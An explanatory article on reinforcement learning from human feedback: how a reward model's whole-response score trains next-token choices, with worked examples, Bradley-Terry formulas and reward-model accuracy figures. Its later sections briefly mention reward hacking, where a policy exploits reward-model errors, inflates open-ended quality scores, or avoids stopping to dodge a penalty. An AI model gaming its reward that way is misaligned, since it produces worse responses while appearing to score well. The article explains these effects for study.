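# Reinforcement learning from a reward model in language models: how a score for a whole response changes next-token choices, and why this should bring outputs closer to what people expect

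## Next-token prediction and the three stages of training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second network learns from those comparisons to score any response, and an optimisation algorithm changes the language model so that its responses score higher. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini all went through this kind of training, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024).

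A language model generates a response one token, or small piece of text, at a time, choosing each token using probabilities shaped by earlier training. The reward model scores the whole response, and later training must use that score to change the probabilities of individual tokens.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can produce. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, compared seven vocabularies, which range from 50,257 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 to 262,145 for Google's Gemma 3 of 2025. English text takes about 1.3 tokens per word in the vocabulary of gpt-oss, a 2025 OpenAI model, while the average Hindi word takes seven or eight in GPT-2's. A smaller vocabulary saves memory but requires more tokens for the same text, as with the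 smallest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which has 64,256 tokens where the larger models have 250,624. Vocabularies also contain a few special tokens that don't stand for any text. One of them is the end-of-sequence token, and generation stops when the model produces it.

For a given prompt and the text written so far, the last layer of the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and it can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole list of logits into probabilities:

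$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over every token $u$ in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "a" and "located", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the logit of "Paris" rises to 3 and the other two stay the same, the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.84, while "a" falls to 0.11 and "located" to 0.04. Any training step that makes one token more likely in some position must lower the total probability of the other tokens in that position. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the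 probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses, and reinforcement learning depends on that variation. Developers can reduce this variation by dividing all the logits by a number below 1, called the temperature, before the softmax. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 when their model continued passages from books in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). In the three-token example, that setting would raise the probability of "Paris" from 0.67 to 0.77.

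The probability of a whole response follows from these single steps. The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Nathan Lambert's textbook on the subject, gives the standard factorisation, which for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens reads:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Multiplying these factors is an exact rule of probability and does not assume that the tokens are independent. Models that work this way are called autoregressive because each prediction takes the model's earlier output as part of its input. If "Paris" has probability 0.67, the full stop after it 0.9 and the end-of-sequence token 0.8, the response "Paris." has probability 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.48. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. A response of 200 tokens,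 each with probability 0.9, has a total probability below one in a billion, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Training can make a response more likely only by making at least some of its tokens more likely where they occur, because a model that predicts one token at a time stores no separate probability for the whole response.

### What pretraining rewards

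A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its logits. They start out random. Pretraining adjusts them on a very large body of text by asking for the next token over and over again and lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a text $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

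The loss at each position depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example above, if the text continues with "Paris", the loss at that position is −log 0.67, about 0.41. If it continues with "located", the loss is 2.41. Pretraining can use so much text because the correct next token is already in it, so nobody has to label anything. The largest *K2-Horizon* model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual material.

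The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. If a certain opening continues one way in 70% of cases and another way in 30%, the best a model can do is give the two continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, even if the 30% is a common misconception. Wang and colleagues make the same point in terms of how strongly each token affects the model during training. Pretraining gives every token a weight of exactly 1, whatever its quality, so the resulting base model cannot tell preferred output from dispreferred output.

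Pretraining thus rewards likely text, and a helpful answer is not always the likely continuation of a question. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in its training text. The model has still learned the answer, and a prompt that shows several questions with their answers will often elicit it by making an answer the likely continuation. But most users do not write prompts like that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

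### The same loss on chosen text

The most direct remedy is to change the training text. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with responses that somebody considers good. The loss is still the cross-entropy of the next token, but developers use smaller steps and much less data. They also usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict what users will ask. In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started with 44.5 billion tokens of demonstrations. They masked prompts and other text that the model was not supposed to produce, which left 27 billion tokens counting towards the loss.

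After this stage a model answers the question about France and then stops, since every demonstration ends with an end-of-sequence token. It is already a usable assistant for many purposes. But as Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, maximising the likelihood of human-written text does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Suppose a model gives most of the probability to "starts" where one demonstration has "begins", and most of the probability to the wrong year in another demonstration. If the correct token has the same probability in both places, the loss penalises the model equally for each.

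Stiennon and colleagues describe two more problems. The model has to spread probability over all the demonstrations, including the poor ones. Also, in training it always predicts the next token after text that a person wrote, but in use it predicts the next token after its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that the demonstrations never covered.

Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on the same demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model began to overfit and its cross-entropy loss on demonstrations held back for testing stopped improving, but further passes still raised the ratings that people gave to its responses. This suggests that the loss is not a good measure of response quality.

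### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by grading the actions it chooses instead of supplying the correct ones. Each grade is a number called the reward, and training changes the policy so that actions that earned more reward become more frequent. Lambert, in *Training Overview*, illustrates this with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At first its policy is close to random, so the heater goes on and off regardless of the temperature, and the room swings between hot and cold. Over many rounds, heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone earns more reward, and the policy settles into that pattern.

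Here the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. Pretraining and fine-tuning have already made most of its responses readable and many of them good, so it does not start from random behaviour, unlike the thermostat. Reinforcement learning therefore shifts probability among responses the model can already write.

The source of the training text also changes. Supervised fine-tuning uses responses that somebody else has written and makes each one more likely. In reinforcement learning the model writes the responses, and even a bad one is useful because training can make it less likely. This deals with at least part of the problem that Stiennon and colleagues describe. The model is now trained on continuations of its own text, and training can discourage an invented fact more strongly than an unusual synonym, provided that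 the reward reflects the difference.

### The usual order and its origin

Pretraining comes first and takes up most of the computing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the canonical sequence after pretraining as supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy optimisation. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI built from GPT-3, is the standard example.

1. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and GPT-3 went through supervised fine-tuning on a set of about 13,000 prompts with responses.
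2. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several responses from the models. From these rankings a reward model, a network that gives a prompt and response one number, learned to score the preferred responses higher.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that came with no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the weights so as to raise the scores.

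Human judgement enters this sequence first as text for the model to imitate and then as comparisons between responses. In the last stage, the reward model scores the responses used for training in place of the contractors, and no person reads them. The second and third stages can be repeated with new comparisons of the latest model's responses, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a single pass is rare in commercial practice.

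The idea of learning a reward from comparisons came from work on control tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which was better. They wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They needed human judgements on less than 1% of what the program did. They built on older work with human rankings, most closely that of Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, which had dealt with much simpler problems. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, in 2019. Their policy generated two million responses during training, far more than people could have judged, while the reward model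 learned from 5,000 human comparisons for style and 60,000 for summaries. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on summaries of Reddit posts, using larger models and supervising the people making the comparisons more closely. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method in 2022 to whatever instructions OpenAI's customers submitted.

Learned reward models are now used alongside verifiers, which are programs or rules that check whether a response is correct. According to Lambert, the final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, used both.

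The order of the stages now varies as well. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the team ran reinforcement learning five separate times, each for a different kind of task and each starting from the model that next-token training had produced. They merged the five resulting models into one and did supervised fine-tuning last. Chang and colleagues kept fine-tuning at the start but followed it with seven more stages. They left RLHF until the end because a reward for open-ended quality is the easiest for a model to raise without writing better responses.

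## The text so far as the state, the next token as the action

Reinforcement learning algorithms work on problems in a standard form, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a transition rule that determines the next state, and a reward. To apply these algorithms to a language model, researchers first have to describe writing in those terms. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) gives a description that later papers, such as *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), still follow.

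Suppose a user asks "Is 91 a prime number?" The correct answer is no, because 91 = 7 × 13. The model can begin with "Yes" or "No", and then either stop or give a reason. To keep the example small, we count the whole reason as one token. The process has the following parts.

- The initial state is the prompt, "Is 91 a prime number?"
- Every later state is the prompt plus all tokens of the response written so far, such as the question followed by "No".
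- An action is the choice of one next token from the vocabulary.
- The transition appends the chosen token to the text.
- An episode is one run of the process, from the prompt to the end of the response. It ends when the policy chooses the end-of-sequence token or when the response reaches a length limit.
- The reward is zero for every token except the last, which earns the score of the whole response.
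- The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step by which it lies in the future. Language-model training nearly always sets it to 1, so nothing shrinks.

In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and response tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the state, action and next state at step $t$ are

$$s_t = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \ldots, y_t)$$

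### Why the state holds the whole text

"Markov" means that the state and the action together must contain everything that matters for what happens next. The last token alone does not meet this condition. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that has reached the word "brown". If the state were only "brown", it would leave out the preceding "quick", which makes "fox" a likely next word. The score also depends on the earlier text. "No" is the right answer for 91 and the wrong one for 97, but a state that held only "No" would be the same in both cases. The whole text so far meets the condition because it is the complete history.

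In practice the state has a maximum size. Chan and colleagues define it as a context window with a fixed number of positions and a placeholder in each position the model has not yet written. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), explains that computation in a standard model grows with the square of the text's length, so developers often cut off the earliest tokens of a long conversation. If those tokens included an instruction from the user, the model chooses its next token without information that the score may depend on, and the Markov condition no longer holds.

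### What the policy controls

Apart from the draw of the prompt, all the randomness in this process comes from the policy, which is unusual in reinforcement learning. In robotics or backgammon, the same action in the same state can lead to different results, because a robot's foot may slip or the dice may land differently. Appending a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. A developer can also return to any unfinished response exactly as it was, which isn't possible with a real robot in the middle of a fall. If the policy then continues that response a hundred times, any difference between the endings must come from its later choices.

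The policy also determines when the episode ends, since the end-of-sequence token is an action like any other. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine when a game ends. Yang and colleagues note that the length of a response is both a product of the policy and an influence on its training. If longer responses tend to score higher, training can make the model less likely to choose the end-of-sequence token where it used to stop.

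A discount factor below 1 would have the opposite effect. For a response of $T$ tokens with a single reward $R$ at the end, the discounted reward at the first token is $\gamma^{T-1}R$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a score of 1 would count as 0.83 for a response of 20 tokens and 0.14 for one of 200. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be a simple way to control length, but hardly anyone has tried it.

### The size of the search

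Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 continue passages from books, with each continuation 24 tokens long. The model chooses each token from 50,257 options, so there are 50,257²⁴ possible continuations, or about 10¹¹³. The policy wrote two million responses during training, a tiny fraction of that number. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, which *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) identifies as a main obstacle to treating a whole text as one action.

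Board games also have enormous numbers of possible sequences, but they offer far fewer choices at each step. A Go player has at most 361 points on which to place a stone. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games of 40 moves a side, and there are more possible sequences of just 26 GPT-2 tokens, or roughly 20 English words. A robot arm has infinitely many possible actions, because the force of each motor can take any value within a range. But it has only a few motors, and a small change in force usually changes the effect only slightly, so what the robot learns about one action carries over to similar ones. Learning may not carry over in this way between neighboring tokens in a vocabulary list, because they may have nothing in common.

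Chess also differs in that it always starts from the same position, whereas a language model starts from the user's prompt, which can be almost anything. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the special difficulties of text generation, since the policy has to do well from initial states that did not appear in training.

Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that the large vocabulary was a core cause of unstable training. In their algorithm, a periodically refreshed copy of the policy picks the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, and the policy samples only from that set. They found this more stable than ordinary PPO.

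A pretrained policy already does much of this narrowing. A network with random weights would give all tokens similar probabilities and produce gibberish, and scoring that gibberish would teach it very little. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, measured the token probabilities of a Llama model after supervised fine-tuning. The model had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but after the first token of a response, about 60% of the probability at each step went to a single token and more than 90% to the top 16.

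If the policy gave its most likely token a probability of 0.6 at each of 24 steps, it would produce the continuation made up of those tokens about once in 200,000 samples. If it instead chose uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary, it would produce any particular 24-token continuation about once in 10¹¹³ samples. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that the huge vocabulary is much less of a problem in practice than in theory. Training also does not have to find a single best sequence, because many different responses to a prompt can be good and the reward model scores each of them.

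The same concentration also limits training to responses that the policy already samples, and this limit probably tightens as training goes on. In *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), models trained with RLHF gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when they continued their own text.

### The whole response as one action

The description so far takes the token-level view, in which every token is a separate action. In the response-level view, also called the contextual bandit view, the prompt is the only state in which the policy acts, the whole response is a single action, and the episode then ends. A "bandit" is a problem with one choice and one payoff, like pulling one of several levers on a slot machine. "Contextual" means that the best choice depends on the situation, which here is the prompt. Lambert and Calandra (2023) describe RLHF this way in *The Alignment Ceiling* because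 the discount factor is 1 and no further action follows the response.

Both views give the same expected reward, which is the average score over all the responses that the policy might write, each weighted by its probability. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the equality for prompts drawn from a collection. For a single prompt it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

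Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ is the score of the whole response and $r$ is the reward for a single token. The left side treats the response as one action, and the right side adds up the rewards of its tokens. The two sides are equal. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so both sides give each response the same weight. Every token but the last earns zero, so the sum on the right is the last token's reward, which is the score.

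We can check this with the prime-number example. Suppose the policy begins with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes", it stops or gives a reason with probability 0.5 each. After "No", it stops with probability 0.75 and gives a reason with probability 0.25. It always stops after giving a reason. The scores in the table are invented.

| Response | Probability | Score | Probability × score |
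|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes, with a reason | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| No | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| No, with a reason | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

At the response level, the expected score is the sum of the last column, 0.9. At the token level, we first compute the expected score from each state. After "Yes", it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. After "No", it is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. The first token is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4, so the overall expected score is again 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9.

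The scores are deliberately flawed in that a wrong answer with a reason gets 1, the same as a correct answer without a reason. A real reward model could have the same flaw if it learned from comparisons by people who liked explanations and did not always check the arithmetic.

The expected reward is the same under both views, so the choice between them affects only how training uses the score. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the token-level view is unnecessary when only finished responses receive a score.

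### Cases that strain the definitions

With real tokens, a reason takes many steps, and the length limit might end the episode at "No, because 91 = 7 ×", before the policy has chosen the end-of-sequence token. *Hista and Numca* (2026) treats reaching the maximum length the same way as choosing that token, so the fragment gets a score. Han and Hu give the reward only for the end-of-sequence token, so the fragment gets zero.

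Whether a reward of zero is a punishment depends on the scale. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted their reward model so that the original model's responses had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, a truncated response with a reward of zero would score the same as an average complete one. To get continuations that ended at a full stop, they gave a fixed reward of −1, one standard deviation below the average, to any without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. Other developers use the limit to shorten responses. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero to every response over the limit and lowers the limit from one round of training to the next. The policy has no access to the limit unless the prompt states it, as it does in another method, LCPO.

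Conversations of several turns are harder to fit into this framework. The simplest solution is to treat each response as its own episode, with the whole conversation up to that point as the prompt. The definitions then hold, but the reward for a response cannot reflect later turns. A clarifying question may get a low score even if it leads to a much better answer in the next turn.

Developers can instead treat the whole conversation as one episode. The transition is then no longer deterministic, as Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *SeeUPO*, because the next state includes a reply that the policy did not write and cannot predict with certainty. At the response level, an episode now has several actions, one per turn, which makes it a full decision process rather than a bandit. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) combines the two levels by giving each turn its own reward at the turn's last token and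 training the policy on it token by token.

Tools also insert text that the policy did not choose. If the model asks a calculator to divide 91 by 7, the calculator's "13" becomes part of the state, because later tokens depend on it, but it is not an action. The probability of the response under the policy is therefore the product of the probabilities of the policy's own tokens, and training should not make the "13" more or less likely. *When Greedy Wins* computes its training signal only for tokens the model generated.

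Some tools keep information that never appears in the text. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model has 20 turns to write a program that passes a formal check. The surrounding software keeps hidden tests and a record of every result, and it computes the score from that record. The text so far is therefore only part of the state. A problem in which the policy observes only part of the state is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Lambert and Calandra model language models in general this way, with the tokens so far as the policy's observation of the state.

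Hidden reasoning, which many models write before the answer that the user sees, fits the definitions because its tokens are also actions and remain in the state. In the program-writing setup, the reasoning affects the reward only indirectly, through the tokens that follow. A model that has just written "7 × 13 = 91" is much more likely to continue with "No", so training can reinforce useful reasoning even if the reasoning isn't used to compute the score.

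These definitions fit only when the model reasons by appending tokens. PENCIL, a method from Yang and colleagues, erases intermediate thoughts, so a transition can make the text shorter. In COCONUT, the model reasons in lists of continuous numbers instead of tokens. The softmax gives such a list no probability because the list is not a choice from the vocabulary.

Changing the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, changes the process even if the text stays the same. Some vocabularies have a token for "91" and others split it into "9" and "1", so the same response can take a different number of actions and pass through different states. With a discount factor of 1, this does not affect the reward. With a factor of 0.99, a 50-word answer would keep 37% of its score if it took 100 tokens, but only 3% if it took 350, which is about the length of 50 words of Hindi in GPT-2's vocabulary.

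Treating the whole response as one action still leaves some dependence on how text is split into tokens. Most vocabularies allow the same text to be built in several ways, for example "prime" from one token or from two shorter ones. These token sequences are different actions with separate probabilities under the policy, even though a reader sees the same response.

An action can also be larger than a single token. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compared whole responses, sentences, short segments and single tokens as actions, using the same starting model and training a reward model for each unit. Segments gave the best results, while sentences and tokens brought no such improvement over whole responses. The paper attributes this to segments having a more complete meaning than tokens while still dividing the response more finely than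 sentences.

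## The reward model's score as the reward

The prime-number example used invented scores. In RLHF, the scores come from a reward model, which learns to produce them from people's comparisons.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records only which of several responses to a prompt a person preferred. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose between responses because people found it hard to give consistent, fine-grained ratings. In their tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores.

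To get from choices to scores, researchers assume that every response has a hidden quality, and that people choose the better of two responses more often the further apart the two are. The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the form used for language models. If $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$ are the scores of two responses to the prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

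$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

This is the softmax again, with two scores in place of a whole vocabulary of logits.

In the prime-number example, "No" with a reason scored 3 and "No" alone scored 1. The gap is 2, so the formula predicts that a person will choose the answer with a reason with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. "Yes" with a reason also scored 1, so the formula predicts that people will choose it over "No" alone half the time.

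Adding 10 to every score for this prompt gives 13 and 11, and the prediction is still 88%, because the formula uses only the gap between the scores. The constant can be different for every prompt, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another. This does little harm, since the later training also depends mainly on differences between scores.

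The reward model learns by lowering a loss on pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. That factor is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the model learns most from choices it predicted badly.

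Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these overlap heavily because each response appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together, which also allowed the model to process each response only once.

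Chaudhari and colleagues emphasise that the formula is an assumption about how a hidden reward leads to people's choices. Its predictions may be false. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that they choose A over C 88% of the time. If they tend to prefer C to A, no set of scores can fit all three results.

The formula also gives the same score gap for a mild preference that everybody shares and for a strong disagreement. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, the same as if each person chose the short answer 60% of the time. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object to single scores for this reason and train a model that produces a distribution of scores for each response.

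### The network

A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. In the GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues used, the last layer turned a list of 1,280 numbers into 50,257 logits. They replaced it with a layer that turned the list into one number. The new layer started with random weights, but the rest of the network had already learned a lot about language from pretraining.

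The reward model reads the prompt followed by the response, and the score is its output at the final token, the only position where it has read the whole text. It can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights, even for a policy with 175 billion, because it saved computation and training a larger one could be unstable.

The choice of starting model affects what the reward model can recognise. Malik and colleagues used the same comparisons to train reward models from several language models. On mathematics, the reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights did better than those built on Llama models with 70 billion.

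### The score in the episode

The reward model's score becomes the reward for the last token, and every earlier token gets a reward of zero. For example, if the response "No, because 91 = 7 × 13." is 12 tokens long, including the end-of-sequence token, and scores 3, the first eleven tokens each get 0 and the last gets 3. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) and the training software *OpenRLHF* (2024) both place the score this way. Both also use a KL penalty, separate from the reward model's score, to keep the policy near the reference model.

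Before training the policy, developers often adjust the reward model's scores. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Others, such as Ziegler and colleagues, also divide by the standard deviation. Division keeps the order of the responses but changes the predicted probabilities. For example, halving a gap of 2 between two scores lowers the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response from 88% to 73%.

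The evidence on whether scaling the scores helps is mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) recommends limiting extreme scores to keep training stable, though it found similar training patterns with and without one form of scaling. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used unnormalised scores and found that training was robust to large differences in the range of scores.

Responses that reach the length limit without an end-of-sequence token need separate treatment. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a case study of training on Reddit summaries, explains that the reward model learned only from its output at that token, so the score is undefined without it. The usual solution is to replace the score with a fixed penalty, which is −1 in that study and −10 in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. The penalty also encourages the policy to finish, but it has to be lower than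 the scores of bad complete responses. If every complete response to a hard prompt scores −3 and the penalty is −1, the policy gets a higher reward by never stopping. *VinePPO* (2024), which trains models on mathematics problems, instead scores the unfinished response.

### Quantities that resemble the score

This kind of training also involves several other numbers or verdicts based on a response or part of one. The table compares them for the example response "Yes" with a reason, which scored 1 despite being wrong.

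| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | Predicted human preference, relative to other responses to the prompt | 1 |
| Human judgement | Which response one person actually chose | Chosen or rejected |
| Verifier's verdict | Whether the answer is correct | 0 |
| Likelihood | How often the policy writes this response | 0.3 |
| Value model's prediction | Average score to come, given an unfinished response | 0.5 after "Yes" |
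| Process reward | Whether a single step of the reasoning is sound | 0 for the false reason |

Likelihood and score are different quantities, although both come from a language model that has read the text. "Yes" alone, "Yes" with a reason and "No" alone each had a probability of 0.3, but their scores were 0, 1 and 1. A value model is even closer to a reward model, since developers often start it as a copy of the reward model. It then learns to predict the reward still to come at every token, while the reward model gives one score at the end.

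A reward model trained on complete responses may be unreliable on unfinished text. Suppose the policy has written "Yes, 91 looks like a prime number, but". This is a bad complete response, because it breaks off and seems to give the wrong answer, but it may be quite a good beginning, because the next words could be "it is 7 × 13". The reward model has probably never seen a response that ends in "but", and its training loss does not determine what score to give one. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. The model still outputs a score for any partial response, and the score alone does not show whether it is reliable.

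A partial response also has no obvious correct score. In the example, "No" scores 1 if the policy stops there, 1.5 on average if the policy continues as usual, and 3 with the best continuation. A value model predicts the average. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a reward model to predict the best case, while *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) trains one to predict the rating of the whole text from every prefix. Both methods use these scores to guide token choices during generation, so they need usable scores for incomplete responses.

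### How well reward models agree with people

People often disagree about which response is better, and this limits how accurate a reward model can be. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other in 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed in 77.3%. To test the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained models on data from four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by people in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by people in the group left out.

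A reward model could do better than 72.6%, because it can predict the majority's choice, while either of two contractors may deviate from it. If the contractors' deviations were random, the best possible accuracy would be between 73% and 84%. It would be 84% if all pairs were equally difficult, and 73% if some pairs were pure toss-ups and everybody agreed on the rest. The InstructGPT reward model predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have, and there may have been room for improvement.

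Later data sets show similar disagreement. Wang, He and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic. When they analysed repeated ratings of the same responses on a scale from 0 to 4, the highest and lowest helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points in 43% of cases. In another data set, people had opposite overall preferences for 46% of pairs, but they agreed completely on harmlessness in 87% of cases.

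RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward model accuracy from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests. In most of its categories, a reward model has to give the highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in the 2025 paper, a Skywork model with 8 billion weights, scored 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety and 98.4% on recognising off-topic answers, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

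In RewardBench 2, the right answer depends mostly on correctness. Reward models are less accurate when the right answer is whatever a person preferred. Wang, He and colleagues list results for a related Skywork model that scored 78.2% on RewardBench 2 but predicted only 70.6% of human preferences between two responses, where guessing would get 50%. That 70.6% was still the highest in their comparison, ahead of GPT-4o at 67.7%.

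A reward model's accuracy also depends on the subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested a public and a proprietary reward model on pairs of responses in which people clearly preferred one. The proprietary model predicted the preferred response 88% of the time in mathematics and 74% in coding. The public model did so 71% of the time in mathematics and 57% in coding. The samples were small, with 120 pairs for mathematics and 195 for coding.

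Reward models do worse still when users want different things. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses in different styles for each prompt and adapted the prompts to express different preferences. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response only 49% of the time. This suggests that reward models learn what people like on average more easily than what a particular user asks for.

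A reward model with high benchmark accuracy does not always train a good policy. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and the quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. But when they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some with top scores hardly helped. Results suffered most when the reward model had started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy, even if both came from the same pretrained Llama model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.

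The link may be weak partly because a benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, while training changes the policy and therefore the responses that the reward model scores. A policy can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is how over-optimisation begins.

### Written judgements, rubrics and AI comparisons

The reward models described so far are scalar models, which directly output one number. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) distinguishes them from two kinds of generative reward model, which write a judgement as text. One is a general language model prompted to evaluate responses, and the other is a language model specially trained to do so.

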